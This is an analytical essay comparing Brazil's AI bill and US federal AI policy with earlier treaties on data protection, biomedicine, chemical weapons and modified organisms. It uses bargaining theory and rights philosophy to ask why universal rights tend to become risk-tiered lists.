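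Some changes made the tiers stricter. Software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime, based on their personality or past behaviour, moved from the high-risk list to the banned practices. Gomes also added a ban on systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the developer intended. He refused to exempt court software that works under human supervision, because people can trust a machine's output too readily.

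One of his stated reasons is flawed. He removed large-scale use from the criteria for classifying systems as high-risk because, he said, most AI systems train on large amounts of data. In the 2023 bill, this criterion concerned the number of people affected, the geographical area, and how long and how often the system was in use, none of which is determined by the amount of training data.

Recruitment is on both lists, so a rejected job applicant keeps most of what the 2023 bill offered, but a rejected borrower may lose the rights to an explanation, to contest the decision and to human review. Brazil's 2018 data protection law still lets borrowers request a review of a solely automated credit decision, but the reviewer need not be human.

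The narrowing came late and concerned lists and thresholds, as the negotiability explanation predicts. By then senators had filed 198 amendments in committee, and the committee had postponed its vote in July. Some of the changes are also consistent with lobbying. Zanatta and Rielli write that Gomes removed protections against mass layoffs at the request of the National Confederation of Industries. They had criticised the November draft as a dilution but welcomed the final text as protective of fundamental rights. Their group had a stake in the jurists' draft, and it had already endorsed the principle behind the change, calibrating "obligations, rights, and duties" to risk.

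### Brazil's bill at the end of 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The Senate's vote for the bill had also shelved Bill 21 of 2020, so the deputies received a much more demanding bill than the one they had passed.

The Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on the bill. On 9 June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his text, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first because any changes by the deputies would send the bill back there. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October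 the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). On 5 November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still treated it as pending.

A separate bill on consumers' rights may restore some of the lost universality. It combines three earlier proposals, and the Chamber's science and technology committee approved it on 23 June 2026. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that consumers could ask for the criteria behind an automated decision, appeal against it and have a person review it. As reported, these rights apply to automated decisions regardless of risk class. One of the examples is credit, which the Senate removed from its high-risk list. Trade secrets would limit what companies have to reveal, and a bill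 for consumers may not help job applicants. The bill had cleared only a committee, so it shows little more than what some deputies want.

### American federal policy from 2022 to 2025

The American sequence began in October 2022, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Blueprint addresses the reader as "you" and sets out five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It reads like a charter of rights, but as a non-binding white paper it created no legal entitlements.

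The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also has risk thresholds. It applies to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, and it asks for explanations that fit the level of risk. It has no tiers, although an appendix gives examples of systems it should cover, including hiring tools.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect rights or safety. The order named two sources for them: the Blueprint and a risk management framework from the government's standards institute. The budget office published a draft for public comment in November 2023 and issued the final memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. It created two classes:

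- **Rights-impacting AI** is the principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential government services.
- **Safety-impacting AI** could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

Agencies had to assess, test and monitor systems in both classes. For rights-impacting systems they also had to look for discrimination, consult affected groups, tell people about decisions against them, offer human review and, where practicable, let people opt out. An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

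Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told the budget office to revise the memo. Its replacement, M-25-21, appeared on 3 April 2025 and merged the two classes into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers effects on both rights and safety.

| Protection | Blueprint, 2022 | Memo of 2024 | Memo of 2025 |
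|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binds federal agencies | Binds federal agencies |
| Scope | Systems that could meaningfully affect people, public or private | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting government uses | High-impact government uses |
| Discrimination | Protection for everyone covered | Agencies must look for it and reduce it in rights-impacting uses | General assessment of effects on civil rights and privacy |
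| Telling people about a decision | Notice and explanation | Notice of adverse decisions; explanation encouraged | No separate duty to notify individuals |
| Human review | Yes | Rights-impacting uses | High-impact uses, where appropriate |
| Opting out | Where appropriate | Rights-impacting uses, where practicable | None |

The first step in the table was only partly a loss of rights. The move to classes in 2024 turned some of the Blueprint's expectations into duties for the first time. This helped people whom a federal agency denied a benefit, although they could not sue under the memo. It did nothing for people rejected by private employers, because the memo covers only the government.

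The second step was a plainer reduction. When it merged the classes, the budget office could have extended the duties specific to rights to the whole new class. It did extend human review, at least on paper, to uses that affect only safety. But it chose to drop the opt-out and the separate duty on discrimination, which fits the new president's stated policy on "social agendas" better than it fits any need for a simpler structure.

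The US case is only a weak test of the negotiation explanation. Agencies and the public could comment on the draft memo in late 2023, but nobody outside the White House had a veto, and the parties did not have to compromise. The sharpest change followed an election, so it shows what a new government preferred but little about which kinds of rule survive bargaining. The case does show that officials can create risk classes without a deadlock to resolve. Agencies' limited staff and the influence of the risk management framework are both possible reasons, and the order's reference to that framework is direct evidence of its influence.

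### The three questions in both countries

Brazil's Senate narrowed three rights and dropped the 2023 bill's guarantee that a human would make the final decision where lives were at stake or harm was hard to reverse. But it also extended the bill's rights to groups as well as individuals, and gave authors and other copyright holders three new rights that do not depend on a risk tier: to learn which works a developer has used, to refuse such use and to be paid for it. The American documents never gave anyone an enforceable right, so the later changes in the United States reduced duties the government had imposed on its own agencies rather than removing rights.

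The Brazilian text adjusts more to circumstances than it did in 2023. For example, it divides duties between developers and users and allows simplified rules for some research and public-interest projects. Several of these adjustments depend on a project's purpose rather than the likelihood of harm, so they are risk scaling only in a loose sense. In the United States, the Blueprint scaled explanations to risk, while the memos attach a common set of duties to each class.

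Brazil's proposals have had risk tiers since the jurists' draft of 2022, and the main change is that three rights now depend on a system's tier. The tiers clearly resemble the EU's, although Gomes presented his version as a departure from the European approach. The United States adopted risk classes only when it turned a white paper into binding policy. Both memos define those classes by a system's effect on people and list uses that agencies must presume to be covered. Agency officials can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, so a person affected by an agency's decision depends on that same agency's judgement of whether the use is covered.

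## Earlier treaties on data, medicine, chemicals and modified organisms

Governments chose between general rights and fixed classes long before anyone drafted a law on AI. Agreements on personal data and medicine gave individuals rights, as some AI proposals do. The later treaties on chemical weapons and genetically modified organisms did not begin as rights texts, so they show how classes help governments agree but not how rights turn into tiers.

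### Two attempts at a list of sensitive data

The OECD, an organisation mostly of rich market economies, adopted non-binding privacy guidelines on 23 September 1980. The OECD (2001) later republished them with a memorandum in which the drafters explained their choices. The group of experts, chaired by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, had to decide whether to write general rules or separate rules for different kinds of data, which would have required a list of those kinds.

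The experts tried several tests of sensitivity, such as the risk of discrimination, but found no set of data that everyone regarded as sensitive. Some European laws already singled out race, religious beliefs and criminal records. American privacy law reflected the opposite view, that whether data are sensitive depends entirely on context and use. A home address is harmless in a phone book but not in the records of a psychiatric clinic. The Guidelines therefore say only that there should be limits to collecting personal data, and leave each country to set them.

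The same experts had much less trouble agreeing on rights. Under the Guidelines, people can find out whether an organisation holds data about them, obtain the data in an intelligible form, get reasons for a refusal, and have wrong data corrected or erased. According to the memorandum, the level of detail in each part depended partly on how far the experts agreed, and the part on individual rights is one of the most detailed. This fits poorly with the negotiability explanation, under which a list should be easier to settle than a right. A list is easy to divide only once the parties accept that there should be one, and these experts disagreed about whether to have a list.

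The experts also considered one broader right, which would have entitled people to the reasons for any adverse decision based on their personal data, such as the refusal of a loan. The idea "met with sympathy", but the group thought it too broad for a text on privacy and dropped it without putting a risk class in its place.

Risk did limit the scope of the Guidelines, which covered only data that posed "a danger to privacy and individual liberties" and let countries exclude data that obviously carried no risk. The experts had trivial cases in mind, such as personal notebooks, but the threshold applied to the whole text, including the rights, which the data protection authorities of 2014 would not have accepted. When the OECD (2013) revised the Guidelines, it removed the option to exclude riskless data, though the Guidelines still apply only to data that pose a risk.

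The Council of Europe was writing a binding treaty at the same time. Its ministers adopted Convention 108 on 17 September 1980, six days before the OECD adopted its guidelines, and opened it for signature in January 1981. The two groups worked closely together, and Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States sent observers to the Council of Europe's committee. Unlike the OECD guidelines, the convention lists special categories of data. Article 6 of *Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (Council of Europe, 1981) covers data on racial origin, political opinions, religious or other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. Computers may process such data only if national law provides appropriate safeguards.

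In the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), the drafters accepted the American view that the risk generally depends on how people use data, but treated the listed categories as exceptions. They included only what every member state considered especially sensitive, and let each state add more. They left out trade-union membership because some countries considered it sensitive only when it was closely connected with political or religious views.

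By 1980 seven Council of Europe states had general data protection laws, and these were already fairly similar. The Council's members could agree on a list partly because they settled for the items everyone shared. The OECD group could not, since at least one of its largest members doubted that any item belonged on a list. The membership of each group therefore probably mattered more than the form of the rule.

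Convention 108 also protected access to data, correction and a remedy if an organisation refused. But it was not "self-executing", meaning that individuals could not rely on it until their own country had passed a law. The drafters therefore described these protections as safeguards that states offer, though they acknowledged that national laws treated them as rights. States could restrict some of them where processing posed no risk, as with statistics that identify nobody. So there was a precedent for replacing rights with state duties, as the Council of Europe's AI treaty later did, but Convention 108 was more specific about what each person should receive.

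### The revision of Convention 108

In 2011 the Council of Europe consulted the public on revising Convention 108, and its committee published new proposals in *Modernisation of Convention 108* (2012). Many of the same governments were negotiating the GDPR at the same time. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018), the drafters took "utmost care" to keep the two texts consistent. A committee finished most of the text in December 2014, another settled the remaining points in 2016 after the EU had completed its reform, and ministers adopted the protocol in May 2018.

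Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), the revision of Convention 108, gave every individual a new right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views considered. It also gave them a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, which is close to the right that the OECD's experts had thought too broad in 1980. This second right applies however minor the result and does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a job applicant could use it even if a recruiter had only consulted the software's ranking.

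Article 10 requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, to examine the likely impact of their processing beforehand, and to build data protection into their systems. States may adapt these duties to the risk, the amount and kind of data, the purpose and, where appropriate, the organisation's size. The explanatory report gives the example of adapting them for a small firm that holds ordinary customer data and does not reuse them for other purposes. Processing without any risk may even be exempt from some of the duties.

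The rights have no such clause. States can restrict them on listed grounds, such as public safety or the rights of others, or for research, archives and statistics where there is "no recognisable risk" to people. Much as in the GDPR, the duties are scaled but the rights largely are not. The drafters deliberately kept the two texts consistent, so this similarity is not independent evidence of a general tendency.

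The list of sensitive data also grew to include genetic data, trade-union membership and biometric data that identify a person. The Czech government had wanted the article to focus on risky processing instead of sensitive data. In comments collected by the Council of Europe, it gave the example of a list of baptisms on a church notice board, which the draft always treated as a serious risk. The final text keeps the categories but covers most of them only when someone processes data "for the information they reveal". A payroll office can therefore handle surnames as ordinary data, but a company that uses surnames to guess people's religion is processing sensitive data.

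The Council of the European Union's *Negotiations on the modernisation of the Council of Europe Convention* (2014) records EU governments' comments from November 2014, including a clear argument based on enforcement capacity. A draft clause required governments to consult their data protection authority on new laws and administrative measures involving data that could "severely affect" people. The European Commission wanted to delete the "severely affect" limit. The United Kingdom objected that the duty would be too broad and "could over-burden regulators", and Sweden opposed the duty because it would create more paperwork. Despite these objections, the final text requires consultation on every measure that provides for processing personal data.

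The Czech government also failed when it argued that vague duties, such as data protection by design, should not carry sanctions. These comments show that governments asked for thresholds to spare regulators and companies, and that such requests could fail.

Governments and the digital rights group EDRi both asked for obligations to be scaled to risk. EDRi's *Modernisation of CoE Convention 108* (2012) proposed that companies report every data breach to the authority but tell the people affected only if the risk was serious or the authority required it. EDRi thought the draft too weak, but it also wanted to avoid burdening small firms. Two years later it attacked the risk-based approach in the GDPR talks. The two positions are compatible, since under the 2012 proposal the authority would have heard of every breach and could have overruled a company that misjudged the danger.

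### Consent and bans in the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, usually called the Oviedo Convention, opened for signature in April 1997 and has few risk thresholds. Doctors may treat people only with their free and informed consent, which patients can withdraw at any time. Separate rules cover emergencies and people unable to consent. The treaty's outright bans include creating human embryos for research and using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex except to avoid a serious hereditary disease, according to a Council of Europe summary.

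The 1997 Oviedo Convention on biomedicine was also meant to be a framework convention. The drafters' instructions, quoted in the Council of Europe's explanatory report, called for "a framework Convention, open to non-member States", with separate protocols on subjects such as organ transplants. The drafters kept rights and bans in the treaty, so choosing a framework does not by itself remove them, though it made removing them easier in the AI negotiations.

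Article 17 sets the "minimal risk" threshold for research involving people who cannot consent, such as young children or people with severe dementia. Normally the research must offer them a real and direct benefit. Exceptionally, research that benefits only others with the same condition or of the same age may go ahead if it involves "only minimal risk and minimal burden" for the person concerned. A legal representative or an authority must also agree, and the research must stop if the person objects. A 2005 protocol defines minimal risk as, at most, a very slight and temporary effect on health. Taking a few extra drops of blood when a doctor is already drawing a sample would probably qualify.

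This threshold permits research that would otherwise be forbidden, whereas the AI Act's high-risk class adds duties. The threshold does not affect adults who can decide for themselves, because researchers need their consent however safe the study is.

Several large countries never joined the Council of Europe's bioethics convention. Germany, Belgium and Poland abstained when ministers voted to adopt the text, according to a note published with it. Clinica's *Europe divided on bioethics convention*, a trade report on the signing ceremony, listed Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the notable absentees. Switzerland ratified the convention in 2008. By November 2025 the United Kingdom and Russia had still not signed, while Sweden, Poland and Ukraine had signed but not ratified, according to a Council of Europe table (2025).

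Germany and the United Kingdom had nearly opposite reasons. In Germany, where doctors had experimented on disabled people and prisoners under the Nazis, critics thought the convention too permissive. DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, from a German reference centre for bioethics, reports that they objected especially to research on people unable to consent and saw it as a departure from human rights, but that most ethicists and legal experts reject this far-reaching criticism. The United Kingdom found the convention too strict, although a British doctor, Michael Abrams, had chaired the working party that prepared the draft. Article 18 forbids creating embryos for research, which British law has allowed licensed researchers to do since 1990.

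Germany stayed out mainly over the exception for research, and another large state mainly over the ban on creating embryos. The treaty's risk threshold did not simply make agreement easier, since it was one of the clauses that Germans found hardest to accept. The drafters could have dropped both the exception and the ban to attract the two countries, but this would have lost other provisions that most members wanted. Instead, Article 36 lets a state join with a reservation on a provision that conflicts with its existing law. Reservations are another way to settle a dispute over a categorical rule, and they leave the rule intact for everyone else.

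By DRZE's count, 29 states have ratified the convention. Countries that have not ratified it may still have similar rules. *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, notes that Germany and the United Kingdom both prohibit heritable genome editing under national law. It also reports that the convention's own ban on such editing remained in place after a long re-examination. The Center is a campaign group that supports the ban, but the example shows that a categorical rule can survive decades of pressure from new technology.

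### One ban and three schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and amount fit that purpose.

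Inspectors could not verify such a ban by checking every chemical in every factory. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, that determine what companies must declare and how often inspectors come. Negotiators sorted the chemicals by how much danger each poses to the treaty's purpose and how much legitimate industry uses it. A very poisonous chemical can still be on the third schedule because manufacturers need thousands of tonnes of it.

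| Class | Examples | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: high risk, little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | Nearly all production; no country may hold more than one tonne in total | Strict regular checks at declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: significant risk, no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times those amounts, with 48 hours' notice |
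| Schedule 3: some risk, large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes, with 120 hours' notice |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes, with 120 hours' notice |

The schedules also control trade. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, apart from minor exceptions. That gave companies a reason to want their governments to join.

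The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it. Chlorine is unlisted because water companies and manufacturers use it widely. But in 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018. If so, this broke the treaty just as using sarin would have. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, governments added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1. Using them as weapons was already illegal, but listing them added requirements for declarations and inspections.

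This is the reverse of the AI Act's right to an explanation, which does not apply to software outside the high-risk class. A country that left a dangerous chemical off the schedules by mistake would weaken inspections but would not make the weapon legal. As a further safeguard against such mistakes, the treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No government used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, so its practical value is uncertain.

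The chemical industry supported the treaty and helped to shape its inspections. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe and Japan advised negotiators through the 1980s, and in 1989 companies and governments met at a conference in Canberra. Some companies opened their factories for trial inspections. The industry wanted to protect trade secrets and to know in advance what inspectors could ask for. The final rules limit the number and length of routine inspections and let a factory shield confidential material if it can show by other means that it is not making weapons.

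Chemical companies helped because Western firms had supplied ingredients for Iraq's chemical weapons, and a credible treaty could help the industry repair its reputation and avoid a patchwork of export controls. In 1997 the industry's main American association lobbied the US Senate to approve ratification, partly because of the coming trade restrictions.

Companies lobbied for a strict ban and a more limited inspection system. This fits the lobbying explanation, which predicts that companies concentrate on the clauses that cost them most. But the inspectorate also had reasons to want chemicals sorted into classes, because it could never visit every plant. The negotiators had worked with lists of chemicals for years before the final bargaining, so the schedules were not simply a way out of a last-minute deadlock.

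### Different procedures for seed and grain in the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in Montreal in January 2000, covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seed, fish or grain. The closest thing it has to a right is held by countries rather than people, since an importing country can refuse a modified organism before it arrives. The main dispute was over which organisms this power should cover.

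Most developing countries, negotiating as the Like-Minded Group, wanted exporters to obtain consent for nearly all modified organisms. The Miami Group of large exporters (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) wanted to exempt bulk grain. Grain from many farms mixes in silos and ships, so asking permission for each modified variety would have been slow and expensive. The European Union wanted the treaty to cover grain and to let countries refuse imports as a precaution. A Compromise Group, including Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, looked for terms that the others could accept.

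Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999, with grain among the main disputes. When governments finished the text eleven months later, they had settled the question by dividing organisms according to what the importer intended to do with them:

- **Release into the environment**, such as planting seed. The exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment, and the country has 270 days to decide. Its silence does not count as consent.
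- **Food, feed or processing**. A country that approves a crop for these uses must tell the others through an online database within 15 days. Importing countries may still restrict it under their own law, and developing countries without such a law can announce that they will decide after a risk assessment.
- **Contained use**, such as laboratory research. The consent procedure does not apply, but the importing country may set its own standards.

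The same modified maize needs the importing country's consent before its first shipment as seed, but not as animal feed. A farmer can plant either, so the classes depend more on declared purpose than on biological risk. The distinction satisfied exporters because it exempted most of their trade from the consent requirement, and importing countries kept the power to refuse grain under their own laws.

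In the final hours, negotiators also settled the wording of documents for grain shipments. The European Union wanted clear identification and the Miami Group resisted. They agreed on the phrase "may contain" modified organisms and postponed the details. In 2006 the members decided that exporters should write "contains" when they know which organisms are in the cargo and "may contain" when they do not.

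Among the older treaties, the Cartagena Protocol best fits the negotiability explanation. Separate treatment for grain emerged from a deadlock and concerned the most disputed question, and a division by use could satisfy the blocs' different interests. The outcome also came close to turning a universal entitlement into a class-based one, since the Like-Minded Group had wanted a much wider consent rule. But that entitlement belonged to governments, which had votes in the negotiations, unlike rejected job applicants, and could exchange it for something else.

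Even after the concession, most of the exporters did not join. The United States could not join because it had never ratified the parent treaty on biological diversity, and by 2025 Uruguay was the only member of the Miami Group to have ratified the protocol.

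## Bargaining theory: why lists are easier to settle than universal rights

The negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol broke their deadlock by splitting one question into several, with one procedure for seed and another for grain. The negotiability explanation generalises from cases like this. Negotiators can remove an entry from a list, trade it for another, move it to an annex or postpone it. A universal right looks all-or-nothing, because it no longer serves its purpose for its supporters if some people are excluded. If this is correct, a proposal that starts with universal rights should tend to end as a list, whatever the parties believe about risk.

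### Six uses of AI and two parties

Suppose two parties are negotiating a duty to offer human review of AI systems' decisions. One cares mostly about rights and the other mostly about cost. The cost-minded party sees some value in having a law, perhaps for legal certainty, and will accept a total cost of up to 10 (the numbers are invented).

| Use | Benefit to the rights-minded party | Cost to the cost-minded party |
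|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 8 | 3 |
| Credit | 7 | 3 |
| Policing | 9 | 10 |
| Schooling | 5 | 2 |
| Chatbots | 2 | 6 |
| Spam filters | 1 | 6 |
| All six | 32 | 30 |

A universal rule costs 30, which is over the cost-minded party's limit, so that party rejects it and nobody gains anything. A list covering only hiring, credit and schooling costs 8, so it passes. It gives the rights-minded party a benefit of 20, more than any other list within the limit.

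The list omits policing, the use that matters most to the rights-minded party, because policing would use up the whole limit by itself. But the parties can divide an entry. If covering only face recognition in public places uses 2 of the limit and yields 3, the package uses exactly 10 and yields 23. The AI Act's filter for listed systems similarly divides each entry. The parties could also leave the rest of policing to a later review, which uses none of the limit for now and lets the rights-minded party hope to have it covered later.

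A right with listed exceptions gives the same result. A clause that entitles everyone to human review except in policing, chatbots and spam filters still covers the same three uses, costs 8 and yields 20. Article 22 of the GDPR has this form, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. So ease of negotiation can explain why a law treats some uses differently from others, but not why the law describes the difference as one of risk.

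The two forms do differ when a new use appears. Suppose landlords start screening tenants with AI, and covering this use would yield 6 and cost 3. The list wouldn't cover it until amended. The right with exceptions would cover it automatically, raising the total cost to 11, which is over the limit. A cost-minded party that expects many new uses should therefore prefer a list, and a rights-minded party should prefer a right with exceptions. This may be the best bargaining argument for lists in a field that changes as fast as AI, though it still doesn't depend on how dangerous the uses are.

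The parties could also keep the rule universal but weaken it. If a duty one-third as heavy has one-third of the costs and benefits, it costs 10 and yields a little under 11. Such a rule would pass, but the rights-minded party would get about half of what the list would give it. The Council of Europe's AI treaty did roughly this, keeping general duties for every system but weakening them.

A list does not prove that anyone bargained. Hiring, credit and schooling are also the only three uses whose benefit exceeds their cost. If the two parties' numbers are comparable, which is a large assumption, an unopposed official who weighed each use's benefits against its costs would write the same list. Policing is more revealing, because when a law leaves out a use that everyone agrees is serious, the reason is more likely to be cost or opposition than a low estimate of the danger.

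### How much a treaty changes

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states may keep their treaties because they choose easy ones. Other scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and his co-authors compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

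In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. With the numbers they chose, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to end it permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. They find the same pattern in real treaties. For example, the SALT II arms agreement of 1979 let the number of nuclear weapons on each side grow by 50 to 70 percent.

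Depth, meaning how much a right would change what states already do, explains some outcomes that the contrast between lists and rights does not. On this view, a state can easily accept a universal right that it already grants. The OECD's experts did not agree on a list of sensitive data, but they did agree on rights of access and correction, probably because several countries' laws already contained those rights. The rights in the GDPR mostly continued those in the 1995 directive. EU governments could likewise accept either a demanding AI treaty or a weak one, since the AI Act would bind them anyway.

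The model's account of punishment fits AI law less well. A country can answer a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, but it gains nothing by denying human review to its own job applicants because a neighbour has done the same. Within a country, courts can enforce a right without the threat of retaliation, so fear of cheating is a weaker reason to avoid deep duties there.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) adds that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that the two stages affect each other. There are usually many deals that every party would prefer to none, but the parties rank them differently. The longer they expect a deal to last, the easier it is to enforce, because each has more to lose by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. In the Uruguay Round trade talks, the United States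 and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon attributes the delay to their expectation that the rules would bind them.

If the same holds for AI law, parties should fight hardest over rights that people can enforce and that are likely to last. Several of the drafts fit this prediction. The White House's Blueprint, which bound nobody, named more protections than the memos that followed it. In the AI Act, a right to complain to an authority survived the final talks, but the right to take the authority to court did not. A list that officials can revise also lowers the stakes, because a party that loses an entry this year can try again later. That may help explain why so many disputed details end up in annexes, though none of these cases was a test of Fearon's model.

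Fearon disagrees with Downs and colleagues about which problem matters more. If fear of cheating were what kept treaties shallow, he argues, leaders should complain about the good deals they were missing and look for better ways to enforce them. He finds some evidence of this in the arms talks of the 1950s and 1960s, but thinks the main obstacle was disagreement over terms. His account of the 1963 test ban shows how a universal rule can become a partial one for reasons unrelated to danger. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests and could not agree on inspections. They settled for a ban that left out underground tests, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests without inspectors.

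### More members or stronger duties

Negotiators often assume that a treaty can have many members or strong duties but not both. In the AI treaty talks, many governments put wide membership first. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this trade-off comes from an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy.

He starts from a voting model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, and those that join vote on a single limit. With simple majority voting, the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven join, the middle member is state six. If only the five most willing join, it is state three, which prefers a much stricter limit. In this model, adding reluctant members weakens the limit for everyone.

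Gilligan lets the treaty set a different limit for each state. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2. One of the four proposes the terms, and every invited state has to agree.

| Arrangement | Proposer | Each of the other three | Fifth state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the fifth state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
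| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, but bringing it in makes the others willing to cut more, and three of them lower their pollution from 0.33 to 0.11. The treaty with more members is also deeper, because the reluctant state gets an easier limit that doesn't apply to the keen ones. The example also shows the advantage of writing the first draft, since the proposer keeps far more of its pollution than the three otherwise identical states.

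The result depends on requiring every invited state to agree. The fifth state would be better off staying out and enjoying the others' cuts. Gilligan admits that real treaties rarely need every relevant state. He also accepts that the trade-off may hold where members adopt one policy, as EU countries did with the euro.

Later studies disagree about the trade-off between depth and participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider it too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the duties are. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it holds when a large group of countries makes its first trade agreement, because their preferences differ most at that stage. The Council of Europe's AI treaty was a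 first agreement among states with very different laws, so by their reasoning it would face the same trade-off.

Gilligan's argument is about duties that vary between states, whereas risk tiers vary duties between AI systems. The closest match in the AI treaty to the compromise he describes is Article 3, which lets each state choose how to deal with private companies but has no risk classes. By analogy, letting duties vary between uses of AI makes it possible to include a use that would prevent agreement on a uniform rule. In the six-use example, a light duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot might cost 1 and yield 1. The package would then cover four uses at a total cost of 9, with full duties for three and a light duty for the fourth. This resembles the AI Act's combination of requirements for high-risk systems and disclosure rules.

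Varying the duties makes an agreement harder to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, because compliance costs differ, but that tailored agreements require much more negotiation. A list has the same drawback, because each entry can be disputed. Brazil's senators filed 198 amendments to a bill that had risk tiers from the start.

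### Can a right be weighed?

The negotiability explanation assumes that rights are harder to divide than lists, but legal philosophers disagree about whether they are. Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument that rights resist trade-offs. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished rights from collective goals, such as economic efficiency. A community may pursue a goal by giving some people less so that others get more, whereas a right protects a particular person's opportunity or freedom even when some goal suffers. In a later book, he called a right "a trump over the kind of trade-off argument that normally justifies political action" (quoted in Möller, *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, 2017).

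In the six-use example, this means that an ordinary economic cost of human review in hiring is not a good reason to deny review to an applicant who has a right to it. The cost-minded party may still vote against the law. Dworkin was describing which reasons can justify a decision, and a party with a veto can block a law for bad reasons. His theory predicts that people who believe in a right will be reluctant to trade it away and will feel that they did wrong if they do.

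Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, holds that constitutional rights are mostly principles, which he calls "optimization requirements". A rule is either followed or broken, but a principle asks for as much as the facts and the competing principles allow. In Alexy, *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, he sets out three tests for a law that restricts a right:

1. **Suitability.** The restriction must help to achieve its purpose. Germany's constitutional court struck down a rule that made falconers pass a shooting test, because shooting has nothing to do with falconry.
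2. **Necessity.** No milder measure would work equally well. The court rejected a ban on puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate, because a label would have protected them.
3. **Balancing.** The more a law damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

For the third test Alexy grades each interference as light, moderate or serious, and suggests the values 1, 2 and 4. The weight of one principle against another is then

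W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

where I is how serious the interference is, A is the general importance of the principle, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. If W is greater than 1, the first principle prevails.

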